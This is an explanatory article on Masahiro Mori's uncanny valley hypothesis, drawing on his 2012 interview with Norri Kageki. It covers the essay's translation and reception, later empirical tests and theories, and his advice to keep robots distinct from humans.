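# What Masahiro Mori said about the uncanny valley in his 2012 interview with Norri Kageki

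## What did Mori propose in 1970, and how did it become famous?

The uncanny valley is the sharp drop in people's affinity for a robot or figure that looks almost human. The Japanese engineer Masahiro Mori (1927–2025) proposed it in a three-page essay in 1970, a year after he became a professor of control engineering at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. He stayed there until 1987, worked on walking robots and on robots that moved as a group, and founded a student robot contest that Japanese television has shown since 1988 (Institute of Science Tokyo, *Obituary*, 2025).

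In November 2011, Norri Kageki, a journalist who writes about robots, interviewed Masahiro Mori at his home in Tokyo. Her interview, *An Uncanny Mind* (2012), appeared the following June in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine and on the website of IEEE Spectrum, both published by the engineers' professional body IEEE. Both also printed Mori's 1970 essay, *The Uncanny Valley* (2012), in the first English translation that he had authorized and reviewed. Kageki translated it with Karl MacDorman, a researcher at Indiana University who had earlier built androids in Japan (an android is a robot with skin, hair and facial expressions, made to look like a real person).

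### The graph

Mori proposed that people's affinity for robots rises and falls as the robots become more humanlike, much as a hiker's altitude rises and falls on the way to a summit because hills and valleys lie in between. He contrasted this with a monotonically increasing function, in which y goes up whenever x goes up, as when pressing the accelerator further makes a car move faster. He thought that people meet so many relations of this second kind that they come to expect them everywhere.

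The horizontal axis of his graph is human likeness, from 0 to 100 percent. The vertical axis is affinity, the warm sense of closeness a figure gives. Affinity climbs from near the origin to a first peak, where a robot is appealing but plainly not human. It then plunges below zero into the valley and rises again to a second, higher peak at full human likeness. Robertson (2020) points out in *No Place for Robots* that neither axis has fixed intervals. Mori took no measurements and gave no equation for the curve.

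Mori explained the curve by placing examples on it. An industrial robot is near the origin because it has no face or legs, only an arm that extends, contracts and rotates, and people hardly feel anything for it. A toy robot is about halfway up the first slope. It is still a sturdy machine, but it has a face, a trunk, two arms and two legs, and children become deeply attached to it. Up to this point, affinity increases with human likeness, so a designer might reasonably conclude that adding skin and a little plumpness to a bolted metal arm would make it more likeable still.

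That reasoning fails for the prosthetic hand. Some of the hands that Mori knew in 1970 had wrinkles, veins, fingernails and even fingerprints. At a glance, such a hand passes for a real one, though it is rather pink, as if fresh from the bath, so its human likeness is high. But when somebody shakes it, the grip is limp and boneless, and the hand is cold. The person realizes that it is artificial, and an eerie sensation replaces the affinity. Mori gave this a negative value, which puts the hand well to the right on the graph and near the bottom of the valley. The hand looks the same after the handshake, but what the other person knows and can feel has changed, and a horizontal axis of likeness has no obvious place for that change.

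Bunraku, a traditional Japanese puppet theater in which three puppeteers in black robes work a figure about a meter tall, raises a related difficulty. Mori conceded that the puppet is less realistic than the prosthetic hand when seen close up. From a seat in the theater, however, its size stops mattering, its hands and eyes move like a person's, and the audience becomes absorbed. He therefore put it on the far side of the valley, on the slope up to the healthy person at the second peak. MacDorman (2019), in *Masahiro Mori und das unheimliche Tal*, a retrospective in German, finds this placement strange. He has the same doubt about two masks from Noh, an older form of Japanese theater. Mori put the mask of an old man on the more realistic side of the valley and the mask of an emaciated ghost on the other, although the first looks no more realistic than the second. Human likeness on this graph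 seems to include what a figure represents and how well somebody performs it, as well as how closely it copies a body.

Movement makes the whole curve steeper. A switched-off industrial robot is, in Mori's words, "just a greasy machine," but people start to feel some affinity for it once it moves its gripper with the speed and acceleration of a human hand. In the valley, movement reduces affinity instead. Mori gave the example of a motorized prosthetic hand made in Vienna and controlled by electrical signals from the wearer's arm muscles, which was already eerie when still and became more so when its fingers closed. He also described a robot built for the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, whose smile turned creepy when it was slowed to half speed.

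The second graph has one curve for still things, with a corpse at the bottom, and another for moving things, with a zombie at the bottom. An arrow from a healthy person at the top of the curve for moving things down to the corpse represents sudden death. Mori guessed that the eerie feeling is part of an instinct for self-preservation, which protects people from nearby dangers such as corpses. He added that he had not yet considered the question deeply.

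The graphs in the English version differ from those Mori published in 1970. Robertson, an anthropologist who worked from the Japanese original, reports that Mori's first graph marks only the toy robot and the bunraku puppet. MacDorman redrew it and added the industrial robot, the prosthetic hand and the healthy person. The positions of the industrial robot and the hand come from Mori's text. MacDorman also removed the label "disabled person", which Mori had placed below zero, in the valley, on the curve showing the effect of movement. Robertson takes the original label as a sign of insensitivity toward disabled people, and the essay's remarks about "pitiful looking" artificial hands give her reading some support.

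The essay closes with Mori's advice that designers aim for the first peak, with moderate human likeness and considerable affinity, because a small failure in trying to reach the second peak sends the figure into the valley. His example was eyeglasses, which do not resemble eyeballs but give the wearer a charming new pair of eyes. He thought artificial hands could be stylish in the same way, and he offered as a model a jointed wooden hand by a carver of Buddha statues, which had no fingerprints and kept the natural color of the wood.

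### Two Japanese words

Part of the confusion about the graph comes from its translation. Mori invented the word on the vertical axis, *shinwakan*. Early English versions rendered it as "familiarity," and MacDorman's 2005 translation with his colleague Takashi Minato opens Mori's *The Uncanny Valley* (1970) under the heading "Valley of familiarity." In *La Vallée de l’Étrange de Mori Masahiro*, which introduces his French translation, MacDorman (2019) objects that nothing can be less familiar than something wholly unfamiliar, whereas Mori's curve drops below zero. For the 2012 translation, Mori himself suggested "affinity." MacDorman accepted it with reservations, since affinity can also mean resemblance, which is what the other axis measures. He advises readers to treat "affinity" as a technical term that combines human warmth with the absence of eeriness. Speaking to Jeremy Hsu for Live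 Science's *Robotics' Uncanny Valley Gets New Translation*, he described *shinwakan* more freely as the feeling of being in the presence of another human being and in synchrony with them, with the negative side being the moment when that synchrony breaks down.

The other word is *bukimi*, in *bukimi no tani*, the Japanese name for the valley. Robertson breaks it down as "bad feeling" and prefers to translate the whole phrase as "valley of eerie feeling." The translation "uncanny" has led many writers to assume, wrongly according to MacDorman, that Mori drew on Sigmund Freud, whose 1919 essay *Das Unheimliche* is usually called "The Uncanny" in English, or on the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch, who wrote about the uncanny in 1906. Mori cited neither man, though Jentsch discussed the unpleasant impression that waxworks make, as Mori did in his interview. MacDorman thinks "eerie" would have been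 clearer, and he kept "uncanny" only because the phrase was by then well established.

### Mori's account of the origin

Mori told Kageki that he had disliked wax figures since childhood because they looked somewhat creepy to him. When engineers began to develop electronic prosthetic hands, the hands gave him the same sensation. The two experiences led him to think about robots in general, and he called the resulting idea an intuition.

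Mori wrote the essay at the request of an editor at *Energy*, a magazine published by the Japanese subsidiary of Standard Oil. The editor was preparing an issue on "Robotics and Thought," and he also invited Mori to a round table with the science fiction writer Sakyo Komatsu and the philosopher and logician Natsuhiko Yoshida. The magazine was for general readers, which helps to explain the essay's images of hikers, shrieking women and mannequins at midnight.

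Robotics had little standing at the time. Mori recalled that people thought it frivolous for a university to work on a "toy," and he felt that everyone was against him. He would have been too embarrassed to ask the Ministry of Education for a grant to start a robot project, and even his students worried about how such work would affect their careers. Mori agreed with Kageki that no robots looked like humans in 1970. The Osaka robot described in his own essay is a partial exception, since its muscular face was evidently an attempt at a human smile. Robertson notes, however, that the robots in a surviving picture catalogue of the exposition look like giant tin toys. Mori extrapolated from hands and perhaps one face to complete robots that nobody had built.

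The Japanese playwright Chikamatsu Monzaemon (1653–1724), who wrote for the puppet theater from which bunraku descends, described a similar reaction more than two centuries before Mori. He told of a court lady who rarely saw her lover and ordered a wooden statue of him, exact down to the number of his teeth. Up close the statue frightened her, her love cooled, and she threw it away. *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (MacDorman, 2025) treats the two men as having observed the same phenomenon, although MacDorman believes Mori did so independently.

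### From *Energy* to worldwide fame

The phrase "uncanny valley" first appeared in 1978, in *Robots: Fact, Fiction, and Prediction*, by the British art curator Jasia Reichardt. She did not speak Japanese. According to MacDorman, the graphic designer Kohei Sugiura gave her a summary of Mori's essay, which she shortened further and printed with Mori's graphs. English readers who knew the idea knew it mostly through this shortened summary, and some journalists dated the essay to 1978.

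Little was published on the uncanny valley for about twenty years. Robertson searched Google Scholar for English-language items on the subject and found 32 for the 1970s, 23 for the 1980s, 40 for the 1990s, 1,400 for the 2000s and more than 11,100 for the 2010s. Her totals include duplicates, but these can hardly account for such a large increase.

Mori told Kageki that people outside Japan began to pick up the idea after a workshop on the uncanny valley in December 2005. The workshop was part of an IEEE conference on humanoid robots in Tsukuba, Japan, and MacDorman organized it with the neuroscientist Christian Keysers and the psychologist Frank Pollick. Mori could not attend because of another commitment, so he sent a written message.

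MacDorman considers this date "not quite correct," and the earlier evidence supports him. Prominent robotics researchers in Europe and the United States were discussing the valley in their papers from 2001. That same year, the computer-animated film *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within* failed at the box office, and critics blamed its nearly realistic human characters. Pollick's *In Search of the Uncanny Valley* describes how the phrase entered popular vocabulary soon afterward. Reviewers used it again in 2004 to criticize *The Polar Express*, whose realistic figures drew a cooler reception than the cartoonish ones of *The Incredibles*. By October 2005, two months before the workshop, its advance notice, neuroinf.pl's *Workshop on Views of the Uncanny Valley* (2005), already described the valley as "one of the most commonly known design considerations" for humanoid robots and synthetic characters.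 Scientific testing began in earnest around 2005, after films had already introduced the idea to the public.

The new researchers relied on a poor translation of Mori's essay. MacDorman and Minato had produced it in 2005 for MacDorman's own reference, working between one and two in the morning in a robotics laboratory at Osaka University. Copies spread, and it became the standard version. MacDorman told Live Science that he felt obliged to fix "that sloppy translation," which led to the authorized translation of 2012.

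Mori was somewhat amused by his fame. He told Kageki that it was nothing to brag about, but that he was "pleasantly surprised." When she suggested that the world had needed forty years to catch up, he agreed, and compared himself to the dog in the Japanese folk tale *Hanasaka Jiisan*, whose barking leads his owners to buried gold. Mori thought he had a good nose for interesting things but lacked the skill to unearth them, so he barked and left the digging to others. If nobody came, he dug a little himself, and then people arrived as if for a gold rush. He described his whole career this way. He had never settled on one specialty after his dissertation, and the uncanny valley was just one of the interesting things he had pointed out.

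### Did the essay really meet "no response"?

The call in Mori's essay went unanswered for decades. Kageki asked how much response the essay received when he first wrote it, and Mori replied, "You could say that there was no response." She then asked when interest began abroad.

In the magazine version of *The Uncanny Valley*, the editors wrote that the essay received "almost no attention" in the years after 1970. *The Uncanny Valley* on the website History of Robotics Research and Development of Japan has nearly the same sentence, so it is probably a copy rather than independent evidence. But the Institute of Science Tokyo says the idea drew "a large response" in 1970, though it gives no example. The best support for Mori is Robertson's search for articles in Japanese, which found four from 1970 to 2000, two of them by Mori.

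MacDorman, by contrast, writes in his German retrospective that the uncanny valley was already orthodoxy among robotics professors when he arrived at Osaka University as an assistant professor in 1997, and that building human-looking robots was generally off limits. He found this odd in a country that had enjoyed mechanical dolls since the seventeenth century and had made a hero of the cartoon robot Astro Boy. He attributes this to politics. The Japanese government was counting on robots to help care for an aging population, and robotics researchers wanted the public to keep liking them. An android that unsettled people might turn opinion against the entire field, so grant committees were reluctant to fund one.

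Hiroshi Ishiguro, who became the best-known builder of androids, worked under these conditions. In 2000, at Wakayama University, he and his doctoral students were secretly building an android by mechanizing a sex doll. It proved that an android could be built, but it was too fragile for research. With the Tokyo animatronics company Kokoro, he then made Repliee R1 in 2001, a copy of his five-year-old daughter driven by nine electric motors. In 2003 they made Repliee Q1, an adult figure with 33 air-driven actuators, which MacDorman helped to program. Even after its success, Ishiguro struggled to find money. He eventually persuaded Hirochika Inoue to finance an upgrade to 42 actuators through NEDO, a Japanese public agency for energy and industrial technology, in time for the 2005 World Exposition in Aichi. The agreement required the laboratory never to show the android switched off or partly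 dismantled, in case the sight harmed the reputation of robotics. The broadcaster NHK, whose newsreader Ayako Fujii was the model for the new face, asked for the same.

MacDorman is not a neutral source, since he belonged to Ishiguro's laboratory. He was also recalling events from fifteen to twenty years earlier, and he names no committee that rejected a proposal. His two accounts differ slightly, as the German version gives Mori's essay as one reason among others for the trouble with funding, while the French version gives it as the reason. Androids were expensive and hard to build, so a cautious committee could have refused to fund them without knowing about the uncanny valley.

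Pollick quotes Toshitada Doi of Sony, whose team asked for an "eight year-old space life form" when designing the small humanoid robot QRIO because they did not want it to look too human. Doi said this choice was based on an idea "passed down" from Mori. Robertson also thinks that Japanese robot engineers knew about the valley well before Reichardt's book, but paid it little attention in their publications until Ishiguro's androids appeared. In *Uncanny Valley revisited*, Gee, Browne and Kawamura (2005) summarized the first investigations and remarked that people had at first used the idea without validating it.

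On this evidence, Mori and MacDorman can both be right. Kageki asked about the time when the essay first came out, and a professor who hears "response" is likely to think of replies, citations and experiments, of which there were almost none. But a rule of thumb can spread without them, in seminars, design meetings and grant reviews, and engineers who avoid making a robot too human have no reason to publish a paper about it. That would explain why Robertson found a nearly empty bibliography for the same years in which MacDorman met a firm professional taboo.

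Nobody has yet documented how the rule spread. Mori's former students may plausibly have helped spread it. He told Kageki that former students of his were leading the project behind Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, but he did not say that he had taught them about the valley or that it had guided their designs. It is also unclear when advice in an oil company's magazine became a rule that a colleague could lose his funding over, and whether Mori, who retired ten years before MacDorman came to Osaka, ever knew about this change.

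## Did Mori regard the uncanny valley as science?

Mori thought the uncanny valley was real, but he did not offer it as a scientific finding. When Kageki asked for his view on the debate over whether it was a scientific concept, he replied that pointing it out had been "a piece of advice" to people who design robots, "rather than a scientific statement." Earlier in the interview he had called the valley "my intuition" and "one of my ideas." He cited no experiment of his own. In his message to the 2005 workshop, which MacDorman reprints in German, he admitted that he had not examined the idea more closely since introducing it.

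In the same message Mori reconsidered his 1970 decision to put a corpse at the bottom of the valley on his graph. By 2005 he had noticed that a dead person's face sometimes looks more pleasant than a living one, because the dead are free of life's conflicts and look calm. He wondered where on the curve such a face belonged. He was correcting the graph the same way he had drawn it, by thinking about what he had seen.

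Mori did not retract the idea in 2012. In the same answer he said he had read of scientific evidence that the valley "does indeed exist," and that he appreciated the research. Later he said he looked forward to seeing other people develop the field. His advice that designers stop short of full human likeness also makes sense only if nearly human robots put people off, and researchers can test that whether or not Mori meant it as science.

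### Does the valley exist?

A proper test needs figures from across the range of human likeness. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eeriness and trust, describes a strict standard from the earlier literature that requires at least five levels between artificial and human, with separate ratings of how humanlike each figure looks. A looser standard accepts three levels. Researchers should also ask about eeriness specifically, since people can dislike a robot for other reasons. The dip should appear in the upper half of the range.

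MacDorman cites two large studies that reproduced the shape of Mori's curve. In 2020, Mathur and colleagues asked 358 people to rate head shots of 182 robots and humans. In 2022, Kim and colleagues asked 539 people to rate full-body photographs of 251 robots. Kim's group, however, found two valleys rather than Mori's one.

Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the uncanny valley's independent and dependent variables*, combined the results of many smaller experiments. Their search found 488 papers, 354 of them empirical by MacDorman's later count. Only 72 studies met all their criteria and reported enough detail to calculate an effect size, and these supplied the 247 effects in the main analysis. The average effect size (Hedges' g) was 1.01, meaning responses to the eerie figures and the comparison figures differed by about one standard deviation. Researchers conventionally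 call anything above 0.8 large.

That average is probably too high. The less precise studies tended to report bigger effects, a pattern that can arise when journals prefer to publish significant results. When Diel and colleagues left out the 66 least precise effects, the average fell to 0.68.

The effect was also larger between the bottom of the valley and real humans (1.34) than between the first peak and the bottom (0.64). The smaller effect matters more for Mori's idea, because only a drop from the first peak shows that there is a valley. People would prefer real humans to androids even if affinity always rose with human likeness.

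Mara, Appel and Gnambs were more cautious in a rival 2022 meta-analysis, *Human-like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*. They included only real robots, which participants had met in person or seen in photographs or videos, and gathered 131 evaluations from 49 studies that used the same questionnaire. Likability rose with human likeness and leveled off about three-quarters of the way along the scale, but it did not fall. But hardly any of the robots looked human enough to be in the valley, and a third of the ratings were of one small humanoid, NAO. Mara and colleagues concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject Mori's central claim.

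They did reject his claim that movement steepens the curve, because moving and still robots followed much the same pattern. The test was weak because only 19 of the results came from still robots, and the people who coded the studies often disagreed at first about whether a robot had moved.

The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they used different material. Diel and colleagues included computer-animated characters, distorted faces and morphs, which are images that blend one face into another step by step. Morphs make it easy to fill the upper part of the scale, but the software can leave ghostly traces, and participants may be reacting to those. Some experiments with artificial faces still found no valley. In 2019, Kätsyri and colleagues reported that affinity for virtual faces rose with human likeness, a pattern they called an "uncanny slope." MacDorman estimated the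 same year that about two-thirds of published studies supported the valley.

### What would count against the graph?

David Hanson, an American designer of robots with lifelike faces, called the uncanny valley pseudoscientific in 2003. MacDorman finds this unsurprising, since most of the experiments on it, including some of Hanson's own, came later. MacDorman also thinks film critics made the idea circular by blaming the valley whenever an animated character put viewers off. This explains no more than saying that morphine makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

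Hanson gave a fuller objection in *Robot Cartoons--Cute; Robot Humans--Creepy* (Scientific American, December 2008). He had found that people's reactions depended on whether a robot's design was creepy, not on how realistic it was. On this view, Frankenstein's monster repels people because he is ugly. A less human robot could still repel people, because, as Hanson put it, a cartoon "can be very abstract and still unsettling."

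MacDorman replied in the same article that the range of acceptable forms narrows as robots look more human. A designer can give a cartoon character enormous eyes, but has much less freedom to change the eyes or head of a realistic figure. MacDorman attributed this to an innate aversion to signs of ill health or infertility. His reply is compatible with much of what Hanson said, because good design may succeed at any level of realism, as Hanson believed, and still be harder to achieve for robots that look almost human.

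The importance of Hanson's examples depends on how literally one reads the graph. If the graph gives the exact affinity for every degree of human likeness, a single appealing near-human face refutes it, and MacDorman accepts that designers can make such faces. He also accepts that abstract robots can be eerie. One example is Lazlo, built at MIT around 2000, which has a simple, skull-like face with two cameras in each eye socket. Telenoid, from Osaka University, and Kaspar, from the University of Hertfordshire, also often unsettle people, although their designers made them less human to avoid the valley.

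MacDorman argues that none of these cases refutes Mori, because the graph was an illustration in an essay, not a formal hypothesis. It shows that the risk of eeriness is higher on the right side, especially when the figure moves. A claim about risk can be true despite exceptions, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though many smokers never develop it.

This defense is reasonable, but using it to dismiss every unfavorable result would make the valley impossible to refute. Mori's claim is about risk, so it should be tested by how often robots unsettle people. If a broad sample of nearly human robots did so no more often than a similar sample of mechanical ones, his advice would lose its basis. The steady rise that Kätsyri's group found is evidence of this kind, unlike a single charming android.

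Some findings are evidence against the graph but don't affect the advice. Diel and colleagues found four studies that used pictures of nonhuman animals, and the effect in these was even larger, at 1.94. Distorted animals can evidently be eerie too, so the horizontal axis may need to measure realism in general instead of human likeness.

The advice would also matter less if eeriness did little harm. In an experiment that MacDorman published in 2019, participants played a patient talking to a doctor, who was either a filmed actor or his computer-animated double. They found the animated doctor eerier but enjoyed the animated version more. Eeriness still seemed to do some harm when the story ended badly for a good doctor, since empathy added less to people's enjoyment if he was animated. *Human-like, Animal-like, or Object-like?*, a 2026 study of virtual doctors, found only weak links between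 a doctor's eeriness and users' experience, none of them statistically significant.

### Mori's argument about brain waves

Mori had read that scientists had found evidence for the uncanny valley by measuring brain waves, but he did not think this explained it. He told Kageki that "the brain waves act that way because we feel eerie," which leaves open why people feel eerie to begin with.

His objection applies well to *In our own image?* (Wang and Quadflieg, 2015). The study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to scan 26 people as they watched scenes of people interacting with each other or with robots. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, varied with how eerie they found the scenes with robots. This suggests where in the brain eeriness registers, but not what causes it. One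 may doubt Mori's view that the feeling comes before the brain activity, since the feeling presumably depends on it, but a correlation explains little either way.

Other researchers begin with a theory about the cause, which is that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive. An android looks human, so the brain expects it to move like a human, and its jerky motion violates that expectation. Ayse Saygin and colleagues, including Ishiguro, tested this idea in an fMRI study published in 2012. According to the Saygin Lab, participants watched body movements by a human, a mechanical robot and an android. The human's and the robot's movements matched their appearance, but the android looked human and moved mechanically. *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, a 2016 review, adds that the android was a copy of the human in the experiment.

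Saygin's team used repetition suppression, in which the brain usually responds less the second time a person sees the same thing. Fitzpatrick, Byrne and colleagues (2025) summarize the result in *Neural correlates of the uncanny valley effect for robots and hyper-realistic masks*. In regions that process actions, the reduction was stronger for the android than for the human or the robot. The android looked like the human and moved like the robot, so neither feature alone can easily account for the difference, which Saygin's team attributed to the combination.

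*Uncanny valley as a window into predictive processing in the social brain* (Urgen, Kutas and Saygin, 2018) followed this up with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp and is closer to the "brain waves" that Mori mentioned. The three agents performed everyday actions such as drinking from a cup, and participants saw them both still and moving, according to *A Review of Possible EEG Markers of Abstraction, Attentiveness, and Memorisation*. The study measured the N400, a signal that appears about 400 milliseconds after something unexpected, such as a word that does not fit its sentence. An android violates expectations about movement when it moves mechanically, but not when it appears in a still picture. The N400 differed between the still and moving conditions, and MacDorman describes it as heightened for a humanlike robot with nonbiological movement.

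These experiments partly address Mori's point. The researchers interpret brain activity as a sign of a violated expectation, and the theory that such violations cause eeriness predicts which figures should be eerie and when. But a person's brain can register a surprise without the person feeling uneasy, so researchers must still connect the violation to the feeling.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues found the same gap in 2025. They recorded EEG while 29 people looked at still pictures of humans, androids and mechanical robots, and while 30 others looked at real faces, realistic silicone masks and Halloween masks. Conventional comparisons showed no convincing difference between humans and androids, but a computer program trained on the recordings could tell the two apart with up to 62 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy peaked about 100 milliseconds after a picture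 appeared, probably because of simple visual differences between the pictures, and again between 500 and 700 milliseconds. The later signal may correspond to the sense of unease, but Fitzpatrick and colleagues leave testing that to future work.

### Mismatched features or doubtful categories?

Psychologists have two main explanations for the eerie feeling. One, which goes back to Jentsch, is that a figure is eerie when people cannot tell whether it is alive or human. The other is that its features are mismatched, as in Mori's prosthetic hand. Kätsyri and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2015 and found little support for the first explanation but strong support for the second. In 2016, MacDorman and Debaleena Chattopadhyay tested the two against each other. Figures seemed colder and eerier as their features grew less consistent in realism, but not as people grew less sure what the whole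 figure was.

MacDorman has suggested three reasons why a mismatch should be worse in a human figure. First, from infancy, people become experts at recognizing faces, hands and bodies, so they notice small faults. Second, they also learn to notice the relations between features, such as how far apart the eyes are, which gives a face more ways to look wrong. Diel and MacDorman (2021) tested nine theories in *Creepy cats and strange high houses* and found support for this second idea. Third, people feel more empathy, attraction and threat toward humanlike things than toward other things.

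In 2017, Kawabe and colleagues disputed the 2016 result with a "stranger-avoidance" hypothesis, which holds that when people cannot easily classify a figure, they categorize it as a stranger and so avoid it. The dispute resumed in 2025, when Sasaki, Yonemitsu and Ariga published experiments with shapes halfway between a circle and a square. People took longer to classify the ambiguous shapes and liked them less. Showing the same shape just beforehand did not help. Showing the word "circle" or "square" helped with some shapes but barely helped with the most ambiguous ones. Sasaki's team concluded that people had given up classifying those shapes.

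Yamada and Sasaki (a different Sasaki) objected in *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon* (2025) that participants had classified every shape, and that a nonsignificant result does not prove that an effect is absent. They suggested giving participants a third option, "unable to categorize." Both sides agree that people like something less when it is hard to classify. But disliking a lopsided circle is not the same as finding it eerie, and Diel and colleagues warn that figures can score low on likability without being uncanny. The experiments with shapes may therefore concern a more general dislike of ambiguity.

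The newest test, by Honda, Shibano and Yanagisawa (2026), in *A Bayesian framework for the uncanny valley in humanoid robot design*, treats doubt and mismatch as two sources of surprise. In their model, an observer sees a face with human likeness y and judges how probable it is that the face belongs to a robot (R) or a human (H). Affinity is then

A(y) = p(R|y) ln p(y|R) + p(H|y) ln p(y|H).

The terms p(R|y) and p(H|y) are how likely the observer thinks it is that the face belongs to a robot or a human. Each logarithm is lower when the face would be more surprising in that category. In the paper's example, a typical robot is at 0 and a typical human at 10. The formula produces a valley, with an affinity of about −2.2 for the typical robot, −3.8 for a face at 6, which fits neither category well, and −1.5 for the typical human. In a version of the model that includes movement, affinity also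 falls as the gap widens between how human a figure looks and how human its movements are.

Honda and colleagues then showed 33 adults a picture of a robot, followed by a face from a series of morphs between robot and human, and asked how familiar the face seemed. Either picture could be sharp or blurred. Ratings dipped for the faces in the middle, and blurring those faces made the dip shallower, as the model predicted. A sharp picture of the robot raised ratings too, although the effect was not clearly confined to robotlike faces. The model also predicted that a blurred picture of the robot would raise ratings of the faces in the middle, but it did not. Honda and colleagues count three of their four predictions as supported. The experiment measured familiarity instead of eeriness, and it used only still faces, so it did not test the part of the model about mismatched movement. They also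 recruited only people without a strong resistance to humanoid robots.

As of late 2026, there is good evidence for a dip when people judge pictures, but much less for when they meet real androids. Mismatched features have more support as the cause than doubt about which category a face belongs to, though researchers still dispute this. Mori's question about why people feel eerie at all is still largely open. Honda's model defines affinity as a lack of surprise, so it assumes that surprising faces are unpleasant. But people enjoy the surprise of magic tricks, and researchers have yet to establish why surprise at a nearly human face feels eerie instead.

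## Why did Mori want robots to stay different from people?

Mori could not say why nearly human robots feel eerie, but he was sure that designers should keep robots different from people. Kageki introduced her interview by noting that some researchers wanted to overcome the valley, while others preferred to keep robots mechanical in appearance. Mori sided with the second group. He gave two reasons without separating them, and only one depends on the engineers' skill.

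### His advice in 2012

Kageki asked whether any robot had crossed the valley. Mori named HRP-4C, an adult-sized robot from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, which has a young woman's face on a plainly mechanical body. He then said that it might still have "a bit of eeriness" in it. HRP-4C was an odd choice, since experiments have linked eeriness to mismatches like a human face on a machine's body. Mori's own uncertainty suggests that designers may find it hard to tell when a robot has crossed the valley.

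Kageki then asked whether designers should still aim for the first peak. "I always tell them to stop there," Mori replied, and he wondered why anyone would take the risk of getting closer to the other side. His 1970 essay had made the same recommendation, citing "the risk inherent" in making robots more humanlike. But he now added that a robot that looks exactly like a human was not even interesting to develop. When Kageki pressed him, he said that he had no motivation to build one, that he found the design of Asimo "more invigorating," and that robots "should be different from human beings."

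Kageki objected that many projects in Japan were aiming for the far side of the valley. Mori doubted that there were many, and said those that existed were "fine" with him. But he thought the task was difficult, and compared it to carving a Buddha statue from wood, where the last touch of the knife may destroy the whole thing.

He had used this comparison in a conversation in Tokyo in autumn 2009, which the artist Paré and the anthropologist Grimaud (2012) published in the French journal *Gradhiva*. He was more specific there, saying that carvers consider the last stroke the most dangerous because they are finishing the area around the eyes, where taking off too much wood ruins the statue. The comparison is imperfect because a robot builder, unlike a carver, can replace a bad face. Still, a builder who fails at the last step has already done the work of all the earlier ones.

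Mori also described two experiments that suggest why he thought the margin for error was so narrow. For a project on beauty at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, he had a women's university photograph all its students, then combined the most beautiful eyes, the most beautiful mouth and so on into one face. The result was far from beautiful, and he concluded that a face needs some asymmetry. In the other experiment, he and his colleagues filmed a person's smile, and in slow motion it became disturbing, like that of the Osaka robot in his essay. If he was right, a robot's face can look wrong even when its builder has copied every feature well, and moving at the wrong speed can spoil a good one. He did not explain who judged the faces or how, so these are anecdotes more than findings.

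### Risk and preference

Mori's first reason is the risk of failure. The following example is an illustration and not his own, and its numbers are invented, because his graph has no units. Suppose a robot at the first peak has an affinity of 0.6 for certain. A robot that gets across the valley has 1.0, and one that fails has −0.8. If p is the chance of success, the average result of trying is

1.0p − 0.8(1 − p) = 1.8p − 0.8.

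This is more than 0.6 only if p is greater than 1.4/1.8, or about 78 percent. A builder with an even chance of success would average 0.1 and would do much better to stop at the first peak.

Better engineering weakens this argument. If p rises to 90 percent, the average is 0.82, and the builder should go ahead. The consequences of failure matter too. A laboratory that can scrap a creepy prototype before the public sees it risks less than a company that has already put the robot on sale. Mori's first reason therefore depends on the state of technology and could go out of date.

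His second reason, that robots should be different from people, does not depend on p, the chance of success. Suppose somebody shares his taste and subtracts 0.5 from the value of any robot that passes for human. Success is then worth only 0.5, less than the 0.6 at the first peak, so the attempt is a mistake even if it is certain to succeed. Better skin and motors would not change this, and neither would experiments on eeriness. But a preference gives other people no reason to agree, and Mori offered Kageki little argument for his.

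Some of Mori's other remarks help explain his preference. By 2005 he had moved the face of a Buddha statue above the healthy person on his graph, as Hsu reported in *'Uncanny Valley' Pioneer Rethinks Creepy Objects*, so he no longer thought an ordinary human being was the best thing a figure could resemble. He also saw little practical need for the human form. When Kageki asked where humanoids would be most useful, he answered that robots could help with many things people cannot do, but did not need to be humanoids. He thought a humanoid would find it extremely difficult to help with housework, and that nobody could build one for the price of a vacuum cleaner or a dishwasher. He also allowed that a dishwasher might count as a robot.

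These doubts were about the form, since he did want robots to help people. In 2009 he told Paré and Grimaud that robots able to give personal assistance were urgently needed and that nobody had yet built one. His point about housework held up for some years. In 2020 Robertson wrote in *No Place for Robots* that the most successful household robots were still appliances such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner. But the point about housework counts against Asimo as much as against an android, so it cannot explain why he preferred one to the other.

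Loyalty to former students may have played a part in Mori's view, though he had such ties to both Asimo and HRP-4C, a robot with a human face. His laboratory began research on two-legged walking in 1971, and Tokyo Tech's *Professor Emeritus Masahiro Mori, founder of Robocon, talks to CNN* (2017) credits his former student Toru Takenaka with developing that work into Asimo at Honda. Mori told Kageki that former students of his were also leading the HRP-4C project.

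### How to stop at the first peak

A designer who follows Mori's advice has to make a robot engaging without copying a person. In his 2025 article on Chikamatsu and Mori, MacDorman explains how this can work by distinguishing two kinds of realism. Surface realism reproduces how a person looks. Conceptual realism conveys a character's intentions and emotions through the character's actions, as in a good puppet play, and it often works better when it departs from real life. Sony's first robot dog, Aibo, expressed itself with colored lights and a wagging tail. Paro, a therapy robot modeled on a baby seal, turns its head toward sounds, which is enough to make people feel it is paying attention to them.

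Even industrial robots, which had no faces in Mori's essay, have moved up the first slope in this way. Robertson describes Baxter, a factory robot with mechanical arms and an animated face on a tablet screen, and explains that eye contact with a robot can help keep the people working near it safe. Even with this face, nobody could mistake Baxter for a person.

MacDorman says art can succeed even with a figure that falls in the uncanny valley, so he does not conclude that androids are always a mistake. As proof, he cites *Sayonara*, a play by the director Oriza Hirata in which the android Geminoid F performs. A theater may want an unsettling figure, but a hospital or a shop usually does not.

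### Did Mori criticize the Geminoids?

Geminoid F is one of a series of androids that Hiroshi Ishiguro's group makes as doubles of particular living people, including Ishiguro himself. Neither Mori nor Kageki mentions Ishiguro or the Geminoids in the IEEE Spectrum version of the 2012 interview, though Mori's advice seems clearly to apply to such androids. The contrast between the Geminoid project and Mori's warning is MacDorman's.

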